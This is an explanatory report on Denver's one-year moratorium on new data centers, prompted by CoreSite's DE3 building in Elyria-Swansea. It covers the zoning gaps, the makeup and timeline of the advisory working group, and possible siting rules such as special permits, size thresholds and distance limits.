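# Denver's data center working group and its rules on energy, water, noise and siting

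## Why did Denver pause new data centers, and what does the pause cover?

A data center is a building that houses computer servers and the power and cooling equipment they need. Email, online banking, video streaming and AI chatbots all run on these servers. Denver, Colorado, has about 50 data centers, and on 18 May 2026 its city council voted to stop taking applications for new ones. The moratorium runs from 21 May 2026 to 21 May 2027 unless the city changes the end date. Denver has no rules written specifically for data centers, and the pause is meant to give it time to write some. On 7 October, the mayor and council named a 26-member working group to recommend those rules, as Booth and Lenz reported in *Denver names data center advisory group amid moratorium* (2026).

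### How big Denver's data centers are

Data centers are usually measured by the power they draw, in megawatts (MW). One megawatt is one million watts. It is a rate, like miles per hour, so a building that draws 18 MW for an hour uses 18 megawatt-hours of electricity.

The data centers behind most of the national argument are "hyperscale" ones, meaning very large. The company Cologix plans a complex around Columbus, Ohio, that will use 800 MW, about as much as a city the size of Cleveland, according to Signal Akron's *Ohio approves last data center exemption before moratorium*. Denver has nothing close to that. Colorado as a whole has about 60 small to medium data centers, most of which developers built on speculation and lease out, as Howard Geller of the Southwest Energy Efficiency Project, a nonprofit, explained to Booth (2026), in *What's the status of massive data centers in Colorado?*

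Counts of data centers within Denver vary. The city's planning department put the number at 46, according to Axios' *Why Denver's considering a data center moratorium* (2026). Only five of those fill a whole building, ranging from 53,000 to 188,000 square feet. At the council's hearing in May, Councilwoman Serena Gonzales-Gutierrez said there were 50, according to Government Technology's *Denver City Council Approves Data Center Moratorium*. The same day, a spokesperson for the data center company CoreSite put the number for the whole metropolitan area at "nearly 50", according to Denver7's *Denver City Council unanimously approves one-year moratorium on new data center construction*.

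These counts are inconsistent. The metropolitan area includes the city, so it should have at least as many data centers, and if Denver has 46 to 50 of Colorado's 60, the rest of the state has only 10 to 14. The sources most likely define "data center" differently. About 41 of the city's 46 share a building with something else, and whether a floor of servers in an office tower counts as a data center is a matter of judgment. CoreSite's figure may be the city's count with the wrong label. The planning department's 46 is the most reliable count because it comes with a breakdown, and "about 50 in the city" is a fair rounding of it.

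Councilman Chris Hinds told the hearing that about half of the city's data center floor space is in council district 10, which covers central neighborhoods such as Union Station and the Golden Triangle. But the dispute that led to the moratorium was over a new building elsewhere, in an industrial zone.

### How CoreSite DE3 came to be built

CoreSite is based in Denver and already runs two data centers downtown. In December 2022 it paid $33.15 million for a 13.6-acre former concrete plant on Race Street in north Denver, according to Data Center Dynamics' *CoreSite seeks tax agreement for Denver data center*. A year later it announced a three-building campus there, totaling about 600,000 square feet, according to APMdigest's *CoreSite Announces Major Expansions in New York and Denver Data Center Campuses*. The first building, at 4900 Race Street, is CoreSite DE3.

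The site is in Elyria-Swansea, which is known together with neighboring Globeville as GES. In the Pagosa Daily Post article *How to View Denver's Proposed Moratorium on Data Centers*, journalist Allen Best described an area with a pet food factory, salvage yards, Interstate 70 traffic and, about a mile away, the Suncor oil refinery. Many residents are Latino, and the housing is among the city's cheaper. Best found it most jarring that the new building is so close to dense housing and a health center.

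The city's planning office could approve DE3 on its own because the building was a "use by right", a land use that the zoning code allows without a public hearing or a council vote. The code had no category for data centers, so planners approved the building as general wholesale trade or storage, a city spokesperson confirmed in The Denver Gazette's *Denver plans moratorium on new data centers* (2026). Darrell Watson, who represents the area on the council, later called this the "first burning concern" in Denver7's *Denver city leaders launch data center working group*, and said that the code had let CoreSite build "without any community meetings".

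The code did not require meetings, but CoreSite held two, in June and October 2024, both in partnership with Watson, according to *Community Questions*, the company's list of answers for residents. Residents had a chance to hear about the building, but they had no forum with the power to refuse it or attach conditions.

The council did get a say on one matter, a proposed tax break. In 2024 CoreSite negotiated a deal with the city's economic development office that would have returned half of the project's sales and use taxes, up to $9 million. Officials took the deal to a council committee that August and faced more than an hour of questions, many about water and power, according to Government Technology's *Denver Data Center Won't Pursue Tax Breaks Amid Concern*. The committee twice postponed a vote. CoreSite then withdrew the request and said it would build the first phase anyway, but it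 did not rule out asking for help with later phases.

Council President Amanda Sandoval apologized for this episode on the night of the moratorium vote. "I'm sorry that I did not stop that data center," she told GES residents, according to The Gazette's *Denver stops new data centers for 12 months*. She also called the council's handling of the request "a misstep". A vote on the incentive probably would not have stopped the project, since CoreSite went ahead without the money. But when the company withdrew its request, it still had to finish its site development plan and get a building permit. A moratorium or a zoning code change at that point might have applied to the project, and nobody had proposed either.

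#### Size and power draw

Published figures for DE3's floor space differ, partly because the plans changed. Reports from 2024 describe a first building of 97,000 square feet. CoreSite now gives about 170,000, as does the Denver Gazette, and Axios gives 180,000. For the finished campus, Best's figure of 590,000 square feet is close to the company's original 600,000. DE3 is near the top of the size range for the five Denver data centers that fill a whole building, and the campus would have about three times the floor space of the biggest of them.

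The sources agree more closely on power. Almost all of them give 18 MW for the first building. For the full campus, CoreSite's answers give 66 MW and press reports give 65 to 75 MW, so the two later buildings would each use more power than the first, at about 24 MW. CoreSite describes the 18 MW as "compute power", which suggests electricity for the computers alone, whereas the 2024 report treats it as the building's maximum total use. If CoreSite's wording is exact, cooling and other equipment would add to the 18 MW.

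Comparisons with homes also need care, because they set a data center's maximum power use against a household's average. Plautz (2026), in *The data center debate comes to Denver*, equates DE3 with nearly 20,000 homes, and the 2024 report equates the full campus with about 82,500. Both work out to roughly 0.9 kilowatts per home, which is a household's average use. CoreSite says its data centers run on average at around half of the power they are designed for. At that rate, DE3 would use as much power as about 10,000 homes on an ordinary day.

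Even the full campus would draw less than a tenth of the power of the Ohio complex, a difference CoreSite emphasizes. The company says it does not run "hyperscale – or AI – data centers", which it defines as buildings that serve one company and often train AI models. Dozens of customers rent space in its own buildings, which are typically a fifth of the size. CoreSite is right about size, but its claim about AI is less clear-cut. Axios noted that a CoreSite release from October 2025 presented the new building partly as a response to demand for AI. CoreSite responds that its customers run AI in products such as voice assistants and navigation apps, and do not train models there.

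#### The protests

Most people in Denver first heard of CoreSite's project in mid-October 2025, when Colorado Public Radio reported on it. By then three floors of steel were standing. *Denver Passes One Year Moratorium On Data Centers* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that dozens of residents gathered at the construction site in February 2026 to demand meetings with the company. Hundreds came to a community meeting on 24 February. CoreSite did not attend, citing staff safety, and Alfonso Espino, an organizer with the residents' group GES Coalition, called its absence "a really big slap in the face".

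Some of the anger was about housing for older people next to the site. CoreSite says it got its permit a year before the housing project did and did not know the homes were coming. If so, the city approved homes next to a data center it had already allowed, and nobody was required to consider one project when approving the other.

### From the announcement to the vote

Mayor Mike Johnston and several council members announced plans for a moratorium on 23 February 2026, the day before the community meeting. They expected a pause of several months to review rules on land, energy and water use, zoning, and data centers' effect on other customers' bills. Johnston called Denver "pro-business and pro-climate" in a statement published by Westword. Councilman Paul Kashmann, who had been studying the subject and later sponsored the bill with Watson and Gonzales-Gutierrez, was more reserved, saying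 that "there remains distance between the mayor's view and mine".

Within about a week, the plan had become a one-year moratorium. The council's Community Planning and Housing Committee sent Council Bill 26-0431 forward on 31 March (agenda in tldrgov, *Community Planning and Housing*, 2026). *Denver council considers data center moratorium and multimillion dollar contracts* (Grigsby, 2026) reports that the full council was due to introduce the bill on 13 April and, if it ordered the bill published, hold a public hearing on 18 May. The council evidently ordered publication, because its 27 April agenda lists the bill as pending for 18 May (tldrgov, *City Council*, 2026).

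Colorado's legislature considered two competing bills that spring. One would have offered tax breaks to attract large data centers, and the other would have required them to run on new renewable power. Both failed, which left the state without new rules until at least the 2027 session and made a local decision more pressing. Jefferson County and the city of Longmont moved to limit data centers at about the same time as Denver.

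Nearly 60 people, many of them from GES, signed up to speak on 18 May, and the council heard more than two hours of testimony. Councilman Kevin Flynn said that "storage and trade" did not describe what CoreSite was building, and that the zoning code had not kept up with the technology. The vote was unanimous.

Denver was following a trend. The Gazette's report on the vote cites a tracker that listed 69 jurisdictions with active moratoriums. By October, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or a ban, according to KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Some of the increase is probably due to different definitions, since the later figure includes bans and may include moratoriums that have ended.

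### What the moratorium halts

Council Bill 26-0431 bars the city from accepting or processing certain permit and site plan applications if a data center would be the "primary use" of the property, according to the April agenda in tldrgov. *Denver City Council Approves a One-year Moratorium on Data Centers* (Oladimeji, 2026) lists the covered applications as zoning permits, site development plans, and amendments to them. A site development plan is the drawing that sets where buildings, roads and utilities go on a property, and a large project needs one to proceed.

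The pause applies only to data centers that are a building's "primary use," so on a plain reading a hospital or bank can still apply to put a server room in its own offices. Oladimeji also lists exemptions for facilities that mainly serve communications or telecommunications and for projects that already have their permits. In February the city knew of only one such project under construction, DE3, which CoreSite expects to be operational in late 2026.

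CoreSite cannot get permits for its second and third buildings while the moratorium lasts, and afterward it will have to meet whatever rules Denver has adopted by then. Its approved site development plan shows all three buildings, but the city says it has issued no permits for the later two. Bhakta reports that the moratorium blocks those two. Alex Foster, a spokesperson for the planning department, told Axios in March that it would not stop them, but that they would have to go through review and permitting under any new rules. These accounts are consistent because Foster was describing what happens after the pause. Watson has said that DE3 itself will also have to meet the new rules, though whether it must is a harder legal question.

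The pause has little immediate effect on CoreSite, because the company does not expect to add another building on the site before 2030. City officials said in February that they were unaware of any other planned data center in Denver.

Bhakta reports that the pause lasts up to a year or until Denver adopts its rules, so it could end early. It could also run longer, because the mayor's office and the council sponsors agree that they should extend the deadline if necessary, according to Mile High CRE's *Denver Forming Working Group Around Data Centers*.

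### The arguments over pausing

Business groups differed on the pause but did not defend the lack of rules. Daniel Riley, a vice president of the Metro Denver Economic Development Corporation, told the council that residents were right to want answers about energy, water and community engagement. But he said that "a blanket moratorium on an entire industry is not the right tool" and that it set a troubling precedent for how Denver deals with companies. The pause held up very little construction, so this argument has to be about the city's reputation, and it is hard to test. Data center developers were already avoiding Colorado. Industry leaders told the Denver Gazette in February that eight such companies have their headquarters in the state and none was investing in projects there. They put much of the blame on the lack of tax breaks, which 37 other states offer. A one-year pause in one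 city may not deter developers much further. The Downtown Denver Partnership registered as neutral and called it reasonable to study the effects before writing rules.

Sergio Cordova of Pipefitters Local 208 argued that data centers need maintenance, equipment upgrades and retrofits for years after construction, and that this steady work keeps apprenticeship programs going. Julian Aguilar, an official of an electrical workers' union, expected DE3 to provide at least ten years of wages for the union's members. CoreSite's figures for DE3 show only about 20 long-term employees, compared with a peak of 250 construction workers, but a count of employees leaves out the outside contractors on whom the pipefitters' argument rests. A stronger objection to the unions' argument is that the moratorium does not affect Denver's existing data centers, where most of the maintenance work is. The unions stood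 to lose work only on future data centers, and no plans for another one were on file.

Others complained that a pause was too weak. Jesus Loaiza urged the council to impose a ban immediately, while other speakers wanted the year-long pause to lead to a permanent one. Neighbors described how one more industrial site would affect health and water in a district that already has many. Some council members sounded close to agreeing. "I just don't see how we can even consider allowing this," said at-large member Sarah Parady. Alessandra Chavira, a neighborhood activist, hoped DE3 itself would be shut down and the building used for something that benefits residents.

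A ban on new data centers would not do that, since DE3 already has its permits. This may be why some of the company's fiercest critics focus more on the rules to come. A campaign letter to council members, Action Network's *Ensure the Data Center Moratorium Protects the People*, argues that the moratorium matters only if the city uses the year to pass "a strong, enforceable data center ordinance". Espino made a similar point after the vote, saying the real fight would be over what comes next.

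One resident told the hearing that the moratorium would discourage businesses from coming to Denver. Kashmann answered that the city "is definitely no longer open for unregulated businesses" that seriously threaten the health and welfare of the community, whatever their industry. That answers only part of the objection, because even a company willing to follow rules cannot apply during the moratorium, when the rules do not exist yet. How much this hurts Denver depends on how fast the city writes them. Councilwoman Flor Alvidrez, who voted for the pause, was not confident that it would move quickly. She said the task forces she had seen under this administration had never "worked out", but that the least the council could do was make sure nobody built more data centers in the meantime.

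Asked in August what would happen when the moratorium runs out, Mayor Johnston said the city could extend it, impose tight restrictions or allow no new data centers at all, as the ban's supporters want. The city has not formally proposed any of these.

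## Who is on the working group, what must it produce and how far has it got?

Denver wants advice from the working group before it settles on any of those options. The mayor and council named the group's 26 members on 7 October 2026 and expect their advice by May 2027. As of early December 2026, no recommendations or draft ordinance had appeared publicly.

### Who has a seat

When the council passed the moratorium in May, it had a seat-by-seat plan for the group, Government Technology reported. When the city invited applications in August, Denver7 described a less strictly defined mix of members.

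| Seats for | Plan in May | Description in August |
|---|---|---|
| City council members | 3 | Not mentioned |
| Utilities | 2 | Included, no number |
| Unions | 2 | Included, no number |
| Data center industry | 1 | Included, no number |
| Advocacy groups | 3 | "Nonprofits and neighborhood groups" |
| Community members | 7 | At least 7 |
| Subject experts | 1 | Academia, health care and air quality |
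| City staff (ex officio) | 7 | Not mentioned |
| Total | 26 | At least 20 |

An ex officio member holds a seat because of their job. Some groups let such members vote and others don't, and it is unclear whether this one does.

It is unclear whether the 26 people the city announced include city staff. The May plan adds up to 26 with its seven city staff and 19 without them, so the simplest explanation is that the city kept the plan and counted its staff. But Booth and Lenz describe the 26 as "citizens and experts", an odd label if ten of them are council members or city employees. The plan had also changed by August to include more kinds of expert, so the matching totals could be a coincidence. If the staff are not among the 26, the group has gained seven other members since May. It is also unclear which people and organizations hold each seat.

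Whether city staff can vote could affect the outcome if the group decides things by vote. Under the May plan, residents and advocacy groups have ten seats. That is a narrow majority of the 19 seats not held by staff, but if staff are included, the group has 26 members and the council members and staff together also have ten seats. Utilities, unions and industry have five seats, and the subject expert has one.

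Those five seats are the most likely to go to people who would gain from more construction. Union speakers at the May hearing wanted the work, and an electric utility gains a large customer. The two utility seats presumably belong to Xcel Energy, which supplies Denver's electricity, and Denver Water. The GES Coalition worried about the industry's influence from the start. Its statement, published in Mile High CRE's *City Council Enacts Moratorium on Data Center Development*, said the year "must not become a lobbyist waiting room".

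The industry has only one seat in the May plan, and CoreSite does not seem to have expected to get it. On the day of the vote, a spokesperson told Denver7 that the company looked forward to "observing" the group and supporting it with "accurate information" where possible. Supplying information could still give CoreSite some influence, because data center operators know far more than anyone else about how much power and water their buildings use.

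### How the city chose the members

In May the council expected to bring the group together within weeks, but applications did not open until 21 August. They closed on 4 September. Anyone applying as a community member had to live in Denver. The city said it was holding a public call "to ensure equity and transparency", according to Mile High CRE.

Alfonso Espino, the GES Coalition organizer, criticized how the city was choosing members. His coalition had sent the city a list of suggested members, including environmental advocates and academics who know about data centers and utilities. He told Denver7 that officials kept going "back and forth" between picking members directly and picking them from applicants. Either way, he said, the mayor's office, council members and "a couple of other folks" would choose, which made it "a very politicized working group".

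Espino is right about who had the power to choose. The public call let more people ask for a seat, but it gave residents no say in who got one. Elected officials appoint the members of most advisory groups, and that does not prove that they picked people who would agree with them here. It would be more revealing to know whether anyone on the coalition's list was chosen and how many members live in GES, but neither is clear. The residency rule requires only a Denver address, and the May plan reserves no seats for the neighborhoods around DE3. The Action Network campaign letter had asked for "strong community representation", especially from the people most affected.

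### What the group has to produce

The group has to assess the effects of data centers and recommend policies "in line with current city plans", according to The Gazette. Accounts of the exact subjects vary, but together they cover siting, electricity, water, noise and air pollution. The news site News From The States reported that the measure a council committee approved in March called for a group to define rules on land, energy and water. The ordinance the council passed in May covers water, noise, air quality and the placement of data centers, according to the news site Rocky Mountain Voice. A slideshow shown to the council that month listed zoning, energy use, cooling systems and renewable energy.

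The recommendations could lead to future policies, zoning rules and building codes meant to conserve resources and protect vulnerable communities, according to a summary of the City and County of Denver's *Your Weekly Denver City Council Wrap-Up* (2026). Zoning mostly controls where a data center can go, while a building code controls how a developer builds and equips it. The group could therefore recommend keeping data centers away from homes, setting standards for their cooling equipment, or both.

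The group can also consider whether Denver should allow new data centers at all. Mayor Mike Johnston said in August that one of the questions for the group was "Do we want them here?", followed by how many, where and what kind. Councilman Paul Kashmann described the task as evaluating "if and how we might welcome new data centers". In February, he had said that rules "will or will not make additional data center development possible", according to Mile High CRE's *Denver Announces Moratorium on New Data Centers*. But in the city's August announcement, Johnston predicted an agreement that would be "the gold standard for how these developments should be regulated", which seems to assume that there will be more data centers.

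Kashmann expects public input to help with "crafting needed changes to our city plans", so he does not seem to think that the instruction to stay in line with current city plans rules out bolder options.

Espino wants the group to deal with DE3 first. He told Denver7 that the group "could very much start from here", and he feared that it would do nothing about the building that had caused the dispute. Councilman Darrell Watson expects DE3 to have to follow the new rules too, but they will probably come after the building opens.

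### Meetings, money and the late start

Denver is putting $400,000 from its Climate Protection Fund toward running the process. Two outside firms, Group 14 Engineering and Civic Consulting Collaborative, are leading the working group's sessions and the wider public engagement. The city has set up a website, and as of August it planned to hold meetings, small neighborhood gatherings and other outreach through the rest of 2026 and into 2027. It is unclear how often the working group has met since October.

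Councilwoman Flor Alvidrez's doubts about task forces look fairly reasonable so far. Government Technology reported that she was one of several council members who criticized the decision to set up a group instead of acting immediately. By the time the group had members, 139 of the moratorium's 365 days had passed. Espino called the wait "really shameful". But the city did meet its later timetable. In August it promised to name the members by the end of October, and it named them more than three weeks early.

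Johnston defended the pace, saying that "we don't want to rush into a solution that the residents don't want". The delay does little harm with respect to new data centers, because the city cannot process applications for them in the meantime. It matters more to people living next to DE3, who must wait longer to learn whether any new rules will apply there.

### From advice to law

The working group can only recommend rules, and the council has to pass an ordinance to give them legal force. CoreSite's spokesperson incorrectly said in May that "any potential regulations will be established by the working group". Espino predicted "a bunch of recommendations that they don't have to take" and said the process felt like "a dog and pony show".

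The sponsors have not guaranteed that the council will adopt the working group's recommendations. Watson said in the August announcement that the group would "drive" the writing of regulations and that the regulations would be "rooted in community voices and priorities". The council seems more likely to adopt some of the recommendations and weaken or drop others than to ignore the group completely. Under the May plan, three of the council's 13 members sit on the group and would have a reason to defend its work. They would need four more votes for a majority, and the council approved the moratorium unanimously.

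The group will meet through the spring and make its recommendations by May 2027, and the council will take up a package of policies that summer, according to Axios' *Colorado communities split on data center boom*. The moratorium ends on 21 May, so unless the council extends it or moves faster than planned, it will expire before the new rules exist.

During that gap the city would have to accept data center applications again, under the same zoning code that allowed DE3. A developer who applied in June could argue that the rules in force then should apply to the project, even if the council passed stricter ones in August. This would defeat one of the GES Coalition's main demands, for binding protections "before the next approval, expansion, permit, or utility agreement".

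It is unclear how many developers would take the opportunity. No new project seemed imminent when the city announced the pause, but companies that know a gap is coming have time to prepare an application. CoreSite would also have a reason to seek permits early for its second and third buildings if it expected the new rules to be expensive.

The obvious solution is to extend the moratorium, which the mayor's office and the sponsors agree they should do if necessary. On the current schedule it will be necessary, but as of early December no formal proposal to extend it had appeared publicly. The council created the moratorium by ordinance, so it would presumably need another ordinance to extend it. The original bill took effect just over seven weeks after it left committee. An extension that moved at the same speed would have to leave committee by the end of March 2027, before the council has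 the group's recommendations, which may not arrive until May.

The council would then have to decide how much time to add to the moratorium. About four months would cover a vote at any point in the summer. Johnston's expectations are looser. When Denver7 asked him whether rules could realistically be in place before 2028, he said it was "very possible". If the rules took until the end of 2027, the moratorium would have to be extended by more than seven months.

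## Where can data centers be built in Denver, and how could that change?

If the moratorium ran out before the council passed new rules, developers could again put data centers on industrial land without a public hearing. The Denver Zoning Code, which sets what owners may build on each piece of land, still has no entry for data centers. Councilman Paul Kashmann told Denver7 in August that the city treats them more or less like any other industrial use. Denver7 reported in May that, by the city's count, 71% of Colorado cities have no rules specific to data centers.

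### How the code classifies a data center

Denver's zoning code divides the city into districts and lists the uses permitted in each. CoreSite DE3 is in a General Industrial (I-B) district. Planning officials told residents in February 2026 that they had approved the project as "Wholesale Trade or Storage, General", according to The Denver Gazette's *Denver's Elyria-Swansea residents fight new data center*. That category is a use by right in I-B districts, so it needs no hearing.

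A rezoning can take six months and two public hearings, even for a fairly modest change. The owner of a property in southeast Denver applied to move it from an old business zoning district to a newer one that allows a similar mix of uses in buildings of up to five stories. The city accepted the application on 27 January 2026 and scheduled a Planning Board hearing for 3 June, a council committee review for 9 June and a council hearing for 27 July, according to the City of Denver's *4901 South Monaco Street*. By contrast, CoreSite needed no hearing for a three-building campus on 13.6 acres, because the land already had the right zoning.

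Alfonso Espino of the GES Coalition asked at the February meeting why planners had not at least called for a "large development review", the city's separate process for big sites. It is unclear why they did not.

I-B may not be the only district open to data centers. Councilman Darrell Watson told the same meeting that they are a use by right in "some of the industrial areas". The code also has a less intensive category, "Wholesale Trade or Storage, Light", and enCodePlus' *Denver, CO Zoning Code Sample* lists it among the main uses of buildings in some mixed-use districts, which combine shops and apartments. In certain buildings there, the first 15 feet behind the street front must hold a more active use than storage. It is unclear whether planners would count a small data center as light storage, but if they did, it could perhaps go on the upper floors of such a building.

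When the zoning code doesn't list a use, the zoning administrator decides how to treat it. Anyone who wants to appeal that decision to the Board of Adjustment has 15 days to do so, according to the city's *Denver Zoning Code* page. It is unclear whether the administrator ever issued a formal decision on data centers. If there was one, the time to appeal probably ran out long before most of DE3's neighbors had heard of the project.

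The administrator might also be able to decide that a modern data center is not wholesale storage, though the city has not proposed this. Such a decision would be quicker than changing the code, and it could help if the moratorium lapsed early. But the administrator can only interpret the code, so the council would still have to adopt any rules on hearings or distance from homes.

When Denver adopted its current zoning code in 2010, it left some properties under the older rules, known as Former Chapter 59. The older rules include three industrial districts, the least intensive of which is meant as a buffer between homes and heavier industry, according to the City of Denver's *Zone District Descriptions and Definitions*. If the council wrote data center rules only into the current code, a developer might avoid them by finding a site under the old one. The city has updated parts of Former Chapter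 59 to match the newer code before, so this gap should be easy to close.

### Where the existing data centers are

About half of Denver's data center floor space is in council district 10, in the center of the city. Much of it is hard to notice. CoreSite's DE1 is at 910 15th Street, an old downtown office building that once belonged to the gas and electric company. Lumen, RockyNet and VLEC also run facilities there, with VLEC's in suite 857, according to Baxtel's *VLEC Denver*. Companies cluster in the building because so many networks meet there, and CoreSite advertises DE1 as the most "network-dense" site in the local market. CoreSite's other older site, DE2, is also central, at 639 East 18th Avenue.

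DE3 needed enough land for three large buildings and an electrical substation, which would have been hard to find downtown. Industrial land is the obvious place to look for a site that large.

Watson says this puts the burden on communities of color. He told Denver7 that data centers can go in industrial areas, "which are predominantly communities of color". DE3 fits his description, since it is next to a largely Latino neighborhood. The city's existing data centers fit it less well, because zoning did not steer them to GES, much of their floor space is downtown, and most of them share a building with other uses.

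Watson's claim is more convincing as a prediction. New data centers that need a whole site will tend to go on land zoned for industry, where the code allows them without a hearing. But Denver has only one recent example, DE3, which isn't enough to establish a pattern. A proper test would compare the population around all of the city's I-B land with Denver's as a whole, and locate the five data centers that fill a whole building. If those are mostly in industrial areas near communities of color, his case is much stronger than it appears from the district 10 figure.

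### What the city's plans have to do with it

The working group's recommendations have to be "in line with current city plans". Two plans cover all of Denver: Comprehensive Plan 2040, which sets broad goals, and Blueprint Denver, which applies them to land use and maps what kind of place each area should become. Together they set out a vision of an "inclusive, connected and healthy" city, according to the City of Denver's *Text Amendments*. Neighborhood plans apply the citywide goals locally. Globeville has one, and Elyria and Swansea share another. Both are about a decade old and address conflicts between homes and industry.

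All four plans predate CoreSite's purchase of the Race Street site in December 2022, so none could have taken the project into account. Their general goals can be used to argue for or against it. The goal of healthier neighborhoods is a reason to keep more industry away from homes in GES. But Blueprint Denver also calls for keeping some industrial land for manufacturing and similar employers, and supporters could say a data center belongs there. Opponents could answer that DE3 will have only about 20 long-term employees, very few for a site of that size.

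Colorado law treats a city's master plan as advisory unless the city writes it into its regulations, so a plan alone cannot stop a building. The neighboring City of Lakewood's *Lakewood Zoning Code* (2025) repeats this rule. When CoreSite applied, city planners had to follow Denver's zoning code, regardless of what the plans called for in Elyria-Swansea.

Plans matter more when the council changes the code. A council member or a city department can propose a text amendment, which is a change to the code's wording, but it takes effect only if the council adopts it after taking public comment. One standard is whether the amendment is consistent with adopted plans. This test is fairly loose because the plans are broadly worded and the council decides whether the amendment meets it. The city says that amendments can respond to "industry changes" as well as to plans. The council could therefore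 regulate data centers on the grounds that the industry has changed, even if no plan mentions them.

The sponsors may also want to amend the plans, as Kashmann has hinted. Amendments would help most if a rule appeared to conflict with the plans, such as one barring a type of industry from industrial land. They would also take time, and the schedule is tight.

### What residents and the industry want

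Darlene Rivera, the GES Coalition and its partners make the fullest list of demands in a letter to council members that they are circulating through Action Network. On siting, they want the council to end by-right approval and require a special review with public hearings. Developers would first have to disclose a data center's energy and water use, noise, heat, emissions, wastewater and infrastructure costs to the public.

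They also want a ban on new "large" data centers in "disproportionately impacted communities". The ban would cover Globeville, Elyria-Swansea and other neighborhoods that already face the combined burden of pollution, highways, displacement and flood risk. They don't define "large" or say who would draw the communities' boundaries.

Beyond siting, the campaigners oppose any public subsidy and want strict limits on diesel generators. They want residents to keep overseeing data centers after the ordinance passes, with real penalties for violations. They also want the moratorium to rule out "phased applications", permit amendments and utility agreements that would let a project advance. They probably have CoreSite's campus in mind, since the company is building it in phases.

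CoreSite does not oppose siting rules in principle. Its spokesperson, Megan Ruszkowski, told The Gazette that investment can coexist with "smart land use and environmental standards". But the company disputes that its buildings are an unusual burden. Its answers for residents describe data centers as "essentially large office buildings", generally with less traffic. The claim about traffic is true, but an ordinary office building does not draw 18 MW. If the council accepted the comparison, it would also have a reason to allow data centers in office districts, much closer to where people live.

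CoreSite makes a better argument, that housing dozens of companies' computers in one purpose-built facility uses less energy than having each company run its own. If so, a ban could push some computing into less efficient server rooms, although companies could also rent space outside the city. It is a weak argument against a public hearing, which would not prevent anyone from building an efficient data center.

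A ban would also cost the city tax revenue. According to CoreSite, Denver's economic development office expects DE3 to generate more than $200 million in local sales and use taxes over 20 years, plus $5.5 million a year in property taxes. Those are estimates for a project whose developer was seeking a tax break, but even half as much would be a lot of revenue.

### What the council could change

As of early December 2026, the city had not formally proposed any siting rules. The options below come from residents' demands, tools Denver already uses for other kinds of business, and the AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions*, a guide to local data center policy. The institute wants to help communities "stop, slow, and restrict" data centers, so its guide is useful for finding possible rules but is not a neutral source on which ones are wise.

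#### A definition

The council must make data centers a separate use in the code before it can adopt most other siting rules. The AI Now Institute recommends a broad definition, covering any facility "or portion of a facility" that houses computers for storing, processing or transmitting data. In Denver, that definition could include a hospital's server room, unless the permanent rules kept the moratorium's "primary use" test.

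The council would also have to decide whether to keep the moratorium's exemption for telecommunications facilities. Many data centers both store data and connect networks, so a developer could try to present one as a telecommunications site unless the council defined the exemption carefully.

Another approach is to regulate any building that uses a lot of power or water, whatever its use. This would make it harder for the data center industry to claim that the city was singling it out. But factories would fall under the same rules, and their owners might join the opposition.

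A definition of data centers would have taken DE3 out of the storage category. The council could still allow data centers by right in I-B, so the definition alone would not have required a hearing or a different site.

#### A size or power threshold

The council could apply its strictest rules only to data centers above a certain size. The smallest of the five Denver data centers that fill whole buildings is 53,000 square feet, so a threshold of 50,000 would cover all five and DE3 but exempt most of the small operations that rent part of a building. Groton, Connecticut, set a much lower threshold of 12,500 square feet for its ban.

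Power is a closer measure of a data center's effects, but a threshold set for hyperscale data centers, such as 100 MW, would not cover any in Denver, even CoreSite's full 66 MW campus. A 20 MW threshold would cover the campus but not DE3 alone, at 18 MW. The council could prevent developers from splitting up a project to stay under the threshold by counting every building planned for a site. A power threshold would also weaken over time if computers became more efficient, because developers could fit more computing under it.

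#### A special permit

A special permit, also called a conditional use permit, requires a developer to win approval for each project. The city holds a hearing, can attach conditions on matters such as noise or water, and can revoke the permit if the owner breaks them. This is close to what the residents' letter asks for. Hamilton Nickoloff, a candidate for Watson's council seat, has also called for community meetings before the city approves any permits.

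This would have changed more for DE3 than any other option short of a ban. Besides the company's own meetings, residents would have had a hearing before officials who could refuse the project or set conditions. The city might still have approved it, depending on the standards in the code. A standard as vague as "compatible with the neighborhood" would leave both sides unsure how officials would decide and make any refusal easier to challenge in court.

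The second and third buildings are a more practical test, because the city has not issued permits for them. Developers normally have 30 months after the city approves a site development plan to get building permits. But on 4 May 2026, two weeks before it passed the moratorium, the council unanimously added three years for every plan approved by the end of 2025. The extension was meant to help projects that had stalled because of the market, and there is no sign that the council had CoreSite in mind.

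CoreSite's plan shows all three buildings, and the company was putting up steel for the first by October 2025, so the plan appears to qualify. If the city approved it in early 2025, the deadline would move from the second half of 2027 to the second half of 2030. CoreSite does not expect to add another building before 2030, so the extra time could spare it from seeking approval for a new plan, which is when a special permit would most naturally apply. How far an approved plan protects a developer from new rules is a separate legal question.

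#### Distance from homes

Denver already has experience with distance rules. The city barred adult bookstores and theaters within 500 feet of homes, residential districts, schools, day care centers and places of worship, according to the City of Denver's *Page Replacement Packet for DZC Text Amendment 10* (2016). It also barred more than two such businesses within 1,000 feet of each other. Similar rules for data centers could protect homes and prevent clusters.

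The same 500-foot distance from homes would have been a serious obstacle for CoreSite. If its 13.6-acre site were a square, each side would be about 770 feet long. Homes along one edge would leave a strip about 270 feet deep to build on, roughly a third of the site. One building might fit there, but three buildings and a substation almost certainly would not. The actual effect would depend on the site's shape and where the nearest homes stood when CoreSite applied.

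The housing for older people next door shows a weakness of this tool. "You would never want your mother to live next to this building," Shannon Hoffman told the council in May. CoreSite says the housing got its permit after DE3 did, so a rule that applied only to new data centers would not have kept the two apart. The city would also need a matching rule for new homes near existing data centers. That would restrict where homes can be built, a real drawback in a city short of housing.

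#### Limits by district

The AI Now Institute advises cities to allow data centers only in heavy industrial areas and keep them out of residential, commercial and mixed-use ones. In Denver, this would mostly prevent new small facilities downtown, and few people have complained about the existing ones. The rule would probably not have affected DE3, which was already on general industrial land. It could also make Watson's complaint more accurate by limiting new data centers to industrial areas. The institute acknowledges that these areas are often next to Black and Brown neighborhoods.

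The council could instead remove data centers from the uses allowed in I-B. That change would have blocked DE3, but it would apply to I-B land throughout the city. It would come close to banning large data centers in Denver unless the council also opened other districts to them.

#### A ban in overburdened neighborhoods

The residents propose a more targeted rule, a ban on large data centers in GES. It would have required the city to reject DE3 if it had been in force when CoreSite applied and had defined "large" to include an 18 MW building.

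The simplest way to write such a ban would be a "use overlay", an extra layer of zoning that allows or prohibits particular uses within a mapped area. Atlanta used an overlay district to keep data centers away from its Beltline, a loop of trails and parks. But Denver's code, at least as it stood in 2016, prohibited new use overlays after 25 June 2010. It directed the city to rezone the land or amend the underlying district's rules instead.

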